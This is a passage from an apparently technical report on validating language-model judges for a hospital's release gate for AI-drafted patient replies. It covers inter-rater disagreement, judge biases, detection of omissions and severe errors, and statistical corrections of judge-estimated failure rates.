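Psychiatrists agreed with each other much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, was between 0.09 and 0.30 depending on the scale. They disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about attention deficit disorder.

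Much of this disagreement followed a pattern. One scale measured how clearly a reply stated its limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because they didn't state outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient accepted any reply that suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2. Better training on the scale would not have fixed this, because each psychiatrist consistently applied a clear standard.

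Other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support had a kappa of 0.80 on whether replies soothed the user but only 0.40 on whether they endorsed the user's view. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used four raters and Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters. Alpha was 0.76 for how far a model had recognised the delusion, but 0.17 for whether it had referred the user to help. Even a seemingly factual question like whether a referral was made requires judgment, because raters must decide whether "it might be worth talking to someone" counts as one. The hospital would face the same problem with "tells the patient to call an ambulance".

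Even in mental health, experts can apply a shared standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement with a judge ranged from 0.76 to 0.81. Clinicians using different standards would be very unlikely to agree that closely with the same judge.

### Agreement between people as a ceiling

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's developers found that their grader model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. Many people treat the rate of agreement between humans as a ceiling for a judge. When two doctors disagree, a judge has to disagree with at least one of them, so a judge that agrees with doctors as often as they agree with each other would seem to have reached the limit.

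But a good judge can exceed that limit. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and the experts make mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that was always right would agree with any one expert 80% of the time, and with the majority of three experts about 90% of the time.

A judge can also exceed the limit set by the experts' agreement with each other without being better than the experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, the judges' kappas with the average of the two experts' ratings were between 0.63 and 0.72, even on the measure where the experts' kappa with each other was 0.40. Averaging cancels some of each expert's quirks, and the paper warns against concluding that the judges outperformed people.

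A judge that agrees with clinicians almost as often as they agree with each other can still be dangerous to use in a gate. Imagine 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are borderline and divide clinicians evenly, while 20 others are ones that every clinician recognises as dangerous. Two clinicians will agree on about 90% of the drafts. A judge that behaves like another clinician on the borderline drafts but passes all 20 dangerous ones will agree with a clinician about 88% of the time. The hospital should therefore measure the judge separately on drafts that its clinicians rejected unanimously, because human disagreement can't excuse a miss on those drafts.

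The ceiling set by human agreement can also change. If clinicians disagree because the test message leaves out the patient's age, adding it may raise their agreement and reveal errors by the judge that their disagreement had hidden.

### Cases with more than one defensible label

Sometimes a single clinician thinks either verdict on a draft would be reasonable. A draft might tell a patient with mild chest discomfort to "seek urgent care today", which is right on one reading of the patient's message and too slow on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies conceal the indeterminacy by forcing raters to choose one label.

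Suppose clinicians must either accept or reject each of two drafts, and 30% reject each one. For the first draft, those 30% think only rejection is reasonable, and the other 70% think only acceptance is. For the second, 60% of clinicians find both choices reasonable and half of them happen to choose rejection, while the other 40% think only acceptance is reasonable. The rejection rates are identical, but if the hospital wants to fail any draft that at least half of its clinicians could reasonably reject, only the second draft should fail.

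Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters are forced to choose one label per item, nobody can recover the full set of labels they consider acceptable unless the instructions specify how to choose among several acceptable labels. They also tested how forced choices affect the selection of a judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Selecting a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels could lead to one that performed 31% worse than the judge selected by their own method, which asks raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. Having both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as having them for all items.

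The 31% is a worst case that depends on an assumption about which other labels people would have accepted. The researchers had to model this because the human ratings came from existing forced-choice datasets. The models did differ widely from one another in how they resolved ambiguous cases, so it is plausible that they also differ from people.

The simplest remedy is to write the missing instruction. The hospital could tell graders to reject an emergency draft if any reasonable reading of the patient's message would make the advice unsafe. Clinicians would reject more drafts under this rule, but they and the judge would all apply the same standard.

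### Criteria that change during grading

Even careful instructions may need revision after graders have read the first hundred drafts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen to build automatic checks for a model that picked out names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

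While grading, some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. One of them also admitted to failing outputs that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. If a team doesn't regrade earlier outputs after its criteria change, its calibration set will contain labels from two standards, and the judge will appear to make errors whichever one it follows.

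The study was small and its task was harmless, but the finding is awkward for a release gate, because a gate's rules have to be set before anyone sees the results. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs people see. The hospital can let its criteria change during a pilot on drafts from the baseline and earlier candidates, then finalize them and regrade the pilot drafts before looking at the new candidate's results.

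A new model may still fail in a way no earlier draft did. If a clinician notices such a dangerous failure, the hospital should hold back the candidate, add the failure to its list, and start a new test with the updated list. It shouldn't relax a criterion during a test, even if the candidate's failures look forgivable.

### Votes, adjudication and keeping every label

When three clinicians disagree about a draft, the hospital needs a rule for combining their labels. The table compares three rules. The first column of results is for a dangerous omission that each clinician notices 80% of the time. The second is for a drug interaction that a pharmacist notices 90% of the time and the other two graders notice 20% of the time. The last is for good drafts, which each clinician wrongly rejects 5% of the time. The figures are invented and assume the graders' errors are independent.

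| A draft fails if | Omissions caught | Drug interactions caught | Good drafts failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reject it | 51% | 4% | 0.01% |
| At least two reject it | 90% | 33% | 0.7% |
| At least one rejects it | 99% | 94% | 14% |

A majority vote works well when all the graders have the same knowledge and make occasional mistakes, but it discards a specialist's warning when the other graders lack the knowledge behind it. Averaging scores has a similar problem. If a strict psychiatrist gives a reply 2 and a lenient one gives it 4, the average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's opinion.

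Counting every objection as a failure would fail about 11 good drafts among the hospital's 80 emergencies, which would block nearly every candidate. Adjudication can remove most of these false failures. The clinicians grade separately and then compare their reasons. If they still disagree, a senior colleague decides. This works when someone can resolve the disagreement by pointing to a fact the others overlooked, such as an allergy. It can't show which of the two psychiatrists was right about disclaimers. In that case the adjudicator is choosing a policy, and should write it into the instructions so that the next case gets the same answer.

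Adjudication also has weaknesses. Junior staff may defer to the most senior person in the room, and a panel that discusses only disputed drafts will never correct a mistake that all three graders made. One verdict can also decide whether a release goes ahead, so the adjudicator shouldn't know which version wrote the draft or how many failures the candidate already has.

The third option is to keep every clinician's label and reason. The hospital still has to make a release decision, so it must fix in advance what share of clinicians has to reject a draft for it to fail. But the full record shows how much the result depends on that choice. If two of the 80 emergency drafts were rejected by all three clinicians and nine were rejected by at least one, the medical director should know both numbers.

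For critical failures, the hospital can treat these disputes like disputes over severity, and count any draft that even one clinician rejects as a failure until adjudication settles it. It should also store the original labels alongside the final one. The choice of rule affects the judge's measured accuracy. If the calibration set kept only majority votes, a judge that spotted the drug interaction would usually be marked as raising a false alarm, and one that missed it would be marked as agreeing with the experts.

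## How reliable language models are as judges

A judge works from a grading prompt. For the hospital, the prompt would contain the patient's message, the draft and a rubric (the written criteria a draft has to meet). It might also include part of the chart or a reference answer from a clinician. The judge usually writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict, which ordinary code extracts and counts.

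A language model judge can score a draft, compare two drafts, or pass or fail a draft on one specific criterion. A score from 1 to 10 needs a cut-off before a gate can use it, and the better of two drafts could still be dangerous. For critical failures, pass or fail is best because the hospital can count the fails directly.

Much of this practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred the same answer as a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. These figures, which people still quote, describe a 2023 model and leave out ties. With ties included, agreement on the first part of each question was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. The study measured which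 answers people preferred and largely ignored safety.

### Biases and the experiments that isolate them

The best-known bias in language model judges is that the order of the answers can change their verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two answers of similar quality, and asked each judge to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, and in 75% it favoured whichever answer came first.

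Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated such tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They sent every original prompt twice to see how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted those changes. Swapping the answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts, but at most 6% for any newer judge.

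The order in which answers are presented still affects the verdicts of some models in use. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released up to April 2026. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from half, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B 19.2 points. Flash and Qwen gave almost the same verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, so rerunning a judge would not reveal the bias. The hospital can avoid it by grading each draft alone. If it does compare drafts, it can ask in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match.

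To test for a bias towards longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded version before the original. The longer answers contained nothing new, yet GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose them 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite bias in all five judges from 2026, which penalised padding even when that led them to choose the worse answer.

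Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. But a judge that rewards useful detail and penalises filler could also show no overall correlation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found roughly this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, while the other models it tested preferred longer answers regardless of content. In an emergency draft, padding can delay the instruction that matters, so the hospital should give padding its own criterion.

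Evidence that judges prefer their own text is less clear. In 2023 GPT-4 rated its own answers more highly than people did, but the data were too limited to settle the matter. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had nine models grade answers to 3,800 medical questions. They compared each model's grades for its own answers with those unrelated models gave the same answers. Four of five models gave themselves higher grades, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, models also gave higher grades to a related model's answers, by 4 to 12 points.

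This design controls for the quality of the answers but not for general leniency, since a model that passes everything too readily would look the same. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) found that an apparent preference for related models disappeared after accounting for the type of error. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out, however, that a judge may miss the same errors that related models make when they write, which is another reason to choose a judge from a different model family.

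Some judges grade more leniently than others, even with the same rubric. *MedPsy* (2026) used three models to grade the same answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. One gave the highest scores throughout and another the lowest, though the three mostly agreed on which answering models were best. That agreement is enough for ranking models, but a candidate near a fixed threshold could pass with one judge and fail with another. A team cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because *MeditronFO* (2026) found that the difference between judges varied with the type of criterion.

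Judges can also be too harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which models gave essays lower marks than people did and penalised minor errors that people overlooked. For the hospital, leniency is more worrying. Ghafouri read the explanations behind 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's record but still passed the case.

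A small change to the rubric can have a large effect on how many texts a judge flags. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave a judge 300 short clinical texts, of which 156 contained one wrong statement. They used two prompts that were identical except that one also asked whether the text was complete. No text had anything missing, yet adding this question raised the detection rate from 88% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. The AUC stayed at about 0.8, so the judge flagged more texts without getting better at telling correct texts from incorrect ones.

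*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge will flag legitimate medical inferences if its rubric is worded to treat every statement that isn't in the source as an invention. The judge might fail a draft for mentioning a blood thinner when the chart lists only warfarin, which is a blood thinner.

Lukassen and colleagues report that emotional tone and invented citations sway judges from 2026 about as much as those from 2024. Either can lead a judge to choose the worse answer. The tests probably overstate these biases, because the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and distrusting a made-up citation is reasonable. A hospital can check for bias from emotional tone by having clinicians write plain and warm versions of the same advice and seeing whether the judge's safety verdicts change.

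### A weak judge with flawless output

A judge's scores can be inaccurate without any visible sign. *AGO AI Quality Gate* tested two judges on RAGBench, a public collection of questions, retrieved documents and answers. Both judges scored how well the documents supported each answer in the same 1,200 cases, 100 from each of 12 datasets. GPT-4.1 nano, the cheaper judge, had an AUC of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-4o had 0.783.

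The weak judge's scores were all valid and its explanations were plausible, but its verdicts matched the labels poorly. The correlation between the two (the MCC) never rose above 0.17, whatever cut-off was used. In an earlier trial with 300 cases, the 95% interval for its AUC was 0.495 to 0.631, so the trial did not establish that the judge was better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5).

The stronger judge's AUC ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on ExpertQA. At the cut-off that AGO uses in practice, the judge's MCC ranged from 0.04 to 0.62. With 100 cases per dataset, each AUC could be off by about 0.1, but the gap between the highest and lowest AUCs is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

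Both judges are old (GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the GPT-4.1 family from April 2025), so newer models may well score higher. RAGBench's reference labels came from language models that had been calibrated against human annotations. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels, and a judge that shared the labelling models' mistakes would look more accurate than it was.

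The variation between subjects is less likely to have disappeared. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a benchmark of human preferences but 20th on one with objectively correct answers. AGO requires its users to validate the judge again for each new subject area and whenever the judge's model changes. The hospital couldn't use a good result on legal contracts or exam questions to determine how well the judge grades replies to its patients.

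### Agreement with doctors

OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on whether replies met particular criteria. It used a measure called macro F1. For the criteria marked as met, F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the physician's, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that marked everything as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

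Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. On the same set of cases, *MeditronFO* measured 0.698 for the newer Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, ran a smaller check on 52 of the English cases and found that physicians scored higher than its graders, at 0.728 compared with 0.667 to 0.674. The gap between graders and physicians is small in both comparisons.

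Results on the German medical questions were similar. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority verdict of ten physicians, and an average physician had 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. The weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, had 0.327.

How well a judge agrees with experts depends heavily on what it assesses. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 49 articles and reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks. On complex reasoning, judges agreed with experts only about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In a comparison of five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria. The hospital should therefore validate its judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that grades tone well may still grade emergencies poorly.

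### Detection of severe errors

Ghafouri tested how well judges catch dangerous errors in records of AI agents looking up results and ordering tests and drugs in a simulated hospital records system. The study took correct records and made 416 copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Fixed rules classed 12 of the errors as severe, meaning they could cause permanent harm or death. Six open models then graded the originals and the copies separately.

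| Judge | Detection rate, all errors | Severe errors missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 0 of 12 | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 0 of 12 | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 0 of 12 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 0 of 12 | 3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 4 of 12 | 3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 0 of 12 | 1% |

MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained for medicine, caught more errors than gpt-oss 20B but missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. A team choosing between them on overall detection alone would have picked the more dangerous model. The other five judges missed no severe errors, but with only 12 such cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. No clinician reviewed the severity ratings. Each record contained at most one error, so real failures may be harder to spot.

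Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when failures are rare. If 1% of records contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. Clinicians would need to check the flagged drafts before the hospital counted them as critical failures.

Language model judges have more trouble detecting omissions than added or altered content. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. In 202 pairs they added or altered something, and in 298 they removed a fact that the patient or doctor had mentioned. They then tested eight versions of a judge that read each note with the consultation transcript. For added or altered content, the judges ranked the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Even the best version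 reached only 68% on critical omissions.

In real use, a judge sees one note and has no intact copy to compare it with. The most sensitive version flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes. These judges ran without extended reasoning. A model from another family did somewhat better, catching about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%. People miss omissions too. In a study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, but they caught other errors at about the same rate.

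Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI medical advice were omissions, so a judge that reliably detects only wrong statements could miss many of the failures most likely to harm the hospital's patients.

### Itemised rubrics and better evidence

Omissions are hard for a judge to detect partly because the question "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues tried two ways to make the question more specific. One used a series of prompts to list the facts in the transcript and check whether the note contained each one. It caught 25% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The other did both steps in a single prompt and caught 37%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. The best of the original scoring judges caught 8% at a similar false-alarm rate.

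Even the better of the two methods missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods also failed when the missing fact still appeared in another part of the note. A checklist alone is not enough, since a judge that wrote its own checklist of about 25 items for each consultation still ranked only 65% of the omission pairs correctly.

The hospital's task is easier if it has already listed what each emergency draft must contain. It can then ask the judge specific questions, such as whether the draft includes an instruction to call an ambulance now and whether any part of it suggests waiting first, rather than asking whether the reply is safe. The judge then has to look for particular instructions, although it could still miss a hazard that isn't on the list.

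Written definitions also make verdicts more consistent. When two models graded the severity of missing facts without a rubric, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though that figure comes from a different pair of models and a larger set of facts.

A reference answer helps when the judge might otherwise be misled. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials, including some problems it could solve itself. When they had it solve each problem first and then showed it that solution as a reference, it failed in only three. But a reference can be wrong or incomplete. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers commonly use as references, and each differed from its transcript in at least one important way. If a judge marks drafts against a clinician's reply that omits an allergy,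 it could pass a dangerous draft and fail a safe one.

The judge also needs the facts the feature had. When Ghafouri showed the judges only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Adding the agent's actions helped, and adding the data the records system had returned widened the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates by another 39 percentage points. Also showing the agent's reasoning did not improve results overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. The hospital should give its judge the relevant part of the chart but not the drafting model's explanation of its reply.

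Some failures are easier to catch with ordinary code. In the same study, a rule-based checker caught 70% of misreported values, while the judges caught 35%. The judges caught all the wrong medical codes, and the checker caught none. Across all errors, the checker detected 71%, a majority vote of the judges detected 87%, and the two together detected 97%. The study can't show how many false alarms the checker would add, because all the correct records had already passed it.

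Other failures, such as slow answers, don't appear in the text, which helps explain why the judge and the gate in Maiorano's study agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.13). The hospital can measure these failures directly and use the judge to assess the wording.

### Why panels of judges disappoint

A majority vote among several language model judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes, as with clinicians' votes. If three judges all miss the same 20% of dangerous drafts, the majority vote will miss them too.

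In practice their errors overlap a great deal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The formula for the effective number of independent votes is the same as the one for near-duplicate test cases:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of this kind would help little, because the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and no voting rule can correct an error that every judge makes. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items in the whole test that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

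In medicine, panels of model judges have done little better than single judges. Ghafouri combined six judges and raised the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from 81 percentage points for the best single judge to about 85. Philipp and colleagues searched combinations of up to seven judges. The best, a panel of five, had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that small gain is probably overstated, because they chose the panel using the same questions on which they measured it.

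Choosing a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. At the median, they cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 judges. The order of answers biased all eight, and irrelevant cues tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts where they changed the other judges' verdicts.

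Asking one judge several times helps even less. In the omission tests, taking eight votes instead of one raised the best judge's paired score only from 59% to 63%. If the hospital does use a panel, it should choose judges that catch failures the others miss. It could also send a draft to a clinician whenever any judge flags it.

### Judges that rarely abstain

A judge could also leave a case to a person by abstaining. Philipp and colleagues gave physicians and models the same option to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with the physicians, never abstained. The two smallest models abstained more often, but not much more on hard questions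 than on easy ones.

Asking a judge for its confidence may not help. The prompt in Ghafouri's study asked for the probability that a record was unsafe, but many of the judges gave high numbers for records they had labeled safe. A team that used those numbers without correcting them would have sent the wrong cases to its reviewers.

Probabilities from typed decision models are more useful. In most of the bias tests, an irrelevant cue reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which reversed even high-probability verdicts. The hospital could send low-probability verdicts to a clinician, using its calibration set to choose the cut-off. It should also send a random sample of the high-probability ones, because the cut-off alone would miss a draft that the judge passed with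 high probability despite a missing ambulance instruction.

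## Correcting a judge's results with human labels

Suppose the hospital's judge flags 140 of the candidate's 2,000 drafts, or 7%. The true failure rate could be lower, because the judge flags some good drafts, or higher, because it misses some bad ones. The hospital can use its calibration set to measure both kinds of error and correct the 7% figure. Researchers call this correction calibration, though they also use the word for something else.

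### Two meanings of calibration

A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. For example, about 80% of the answers a judge considers 80% likely to be correct should be correct. Many judges aren't calibrated. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 pairs of answers. When the judge gave the first answer a 60% to 80% chance of being better, that answer was better only 46% of the time. Confidence taken from the model's word probabilities was less accurate, with an average error of 27 percentage points, compared with 12 for the confidence the judge stated. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that these word probabilities rose above 99.9% when judges answered in a structured format. In three Qwen models, they tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

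A team can rescale a judge's probabilities to fit a set of labelled cases, but the adjustment may not suit other tasks. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 judges, most of them small, on eight kinds of task. Platt scaling, a common adjustment, did harm in 34% of transfers from one task to another. A simpler adjustment fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task did harm in 9%.

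The other kind of calibration involves measuring a judge's errors against human labels and using those errors to correct the failure rate it produces. If 2.4% of drafts are bad, a judge that gives every draft a 2.4% chance of being bad has perfectly calibrated confidence, but it is useless for this correction because it can't tell which drafts are bad. A judge that outputs only "pass" or "fail" has no confidence scores to calibrate, but the hospital can still correct its failure rate.

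### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let r be the true failure rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share d of the failures and a share a of the good drafts, so the flagged share f is

f = d × r + a × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

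r = (f − a) / (d − a)

Suppose the hospital's calibration set contains 50 failures, of which the judge flagged 45, and 200 good replies, of which it flagged 10. The detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so the corrected failure rate is

(0.07 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.024, or 2.4%

The corrected rate corresponds to about 47 of the 2,000 drafts. The judge would have flagged around 42 of them, and its other 98 or so flags would be false alarms. The uncorrected rate of 7% was nearly three times the corrected rate.

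The correction divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. If the gap is zero, the judge flags good and bad drafts equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the failure rate. If the gap is small, the division magnifies errors in the other numbers. A judge with high overall accuracy can still have a small gap, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

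The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge had flagged 4% of the drafts, the corrected rate would be −1.2%. The hospital could report this as zero, but that wouldn't show that the candidate never fails, because the 95% interval would still extend to about 2.5%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels.

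A judge that flags nothing may be unable to detect the failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in live use that detected about a fifth of the failure patterns in a set of conversations with transaction software. In one batch it flagged nothing, and the correction couldn't recover the true failure rate from that result. The paper concludes that only independent human data could put a limit on that rate.

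### Where the uncertainty comes from

The hospital's 2.4% depends on three measured rates, and each has its own sampling error. For n drafts graded by the judge, and a calibration set with k failures and g good replies, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( f(1 − f)/n + r² × d(1 − d)/k + (1 − r)² × a(1 − a)/g ) / (d − a)

With the hospital's numbers, this is 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is 2.4% plus or minus 3.7 points, or roughly 0% to 6% after excluding negative values.

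About 87% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the drafts are good and a small change in how often the judge flags them has a large effect on the total. Ten false alarms in 200 replies are consistent with a true rate of 3% or 7% as well as 5%. The corrected failure rate would be 4.6% if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, and zero if it were 7%. The detection rate matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the corrected rate only from 2.4% to 2.7%.

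Having the judge grade more drafts would therefore barely help. Even with unlimited drafts, the upper end of the interval would fall only from 6.1% to 5.8%. If clinicians labelled 800 good replies instead of 200, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the interval would shrink to between 0.2% and 4.5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful interval for small calibration sets. It measures accuracy instead of failure, so its symbols need converting.

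| Symbol in Lee and colleagues | Equivalent here |
|---|---|
| θ, the true accuracy | 1 − failure rate |
| p̂, the share the judge accepts | 1 − flagged share |
| q₀ | Detection rate |
| q₁ | 1 − false-alarm rate |

Their method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each of the judge's two measured error rates, makes a similar adjustment to the flagged share, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. This keeps a judge that made no mistakes in a small calibration set from looking perfect. For the hospital, the adjusted interval runs from 0 to 5.7%. In simulations with 200 labels, a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

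Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between failures and good replies. In the terms used here, the best ratio of failures to good replies is roughly

f/(1 − f) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate)

The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate. For the hospital, the ratio is about 0.11, or 24 failures and 226 good replies out of 250 labels. Using this split reduces the margin of error only from 3.7 to 3.5 points. The formula assumes the judge is nearly perfect, so the flagged share is close to the failure rate. Minimising the standard error directly would leave eight failures in the calibration set. The hospital shouldn't go that far, because eight failures are too few to check whether the judge meets its minimum detection rate.

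### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average error without estimating the detection and false-alarm rates separately. Clinicians label a random sample of the candidate's drafts. The hospital subtracts the clinicians' rejection rate from the judge's flagged share in that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's flagged share on the remaining drafts.

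Suppose clinicians label 250 random drafts and reject six, while the judge flags 17 of the same 250. The judge's rate is too high by 11 out of 250, or 4.4 percentage points. If the judge flags 7% of the other 1,750 drafts, the corrected estimate of the rejection rate is 7% − 4.4%, or 2.6%.

A refined version called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

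failure rate = clinicians' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other drafts − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. For the hospital's judge, the best λ is about 0.26. The table compares margins of error for a true failure rate of 2.4%. These margins are approximate because a random sample of 250 would contain only about six failures.

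| How the hospital uses 250 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with 50 failures and 200 good replies | 3.7 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference, random drafts | 3.0 points |
| Human labels alone, random drafts | 1.9 points |
| PPI++, random drafts | 1.7 points |

The hospital would get a more precise estimate from human labels alone than from the Rogan–Gladen correction or basic prediction-powered inference. PPI++ is slightly more precise than human labels alone because it gives the judge so little weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled cases are a random sample. They also show that for pass-or-fail grades, no standard method can beat PPI++ with the best λ.

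Rogan–Gladen has the advantage of not needing a random sample. Failures make up 20% of the hospital's first calibration set, far more than in real drafts. If the hospital applied basic prediction-powered inference to that set, the judge would appear to overstate the failure rate by only two points (55 flags against 50 failures), and the corrected rate would be 5% instead of 2.4%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that Rogan–Gladen stays accurate when the failure rate differs between the calibration set and the test, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Rogan–Gladen still requires the judge's detection and false-alarm rates to be the same in both.

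### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any unbiased correction could save when people label a random sample. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the judge can multiply the value of each label by at most

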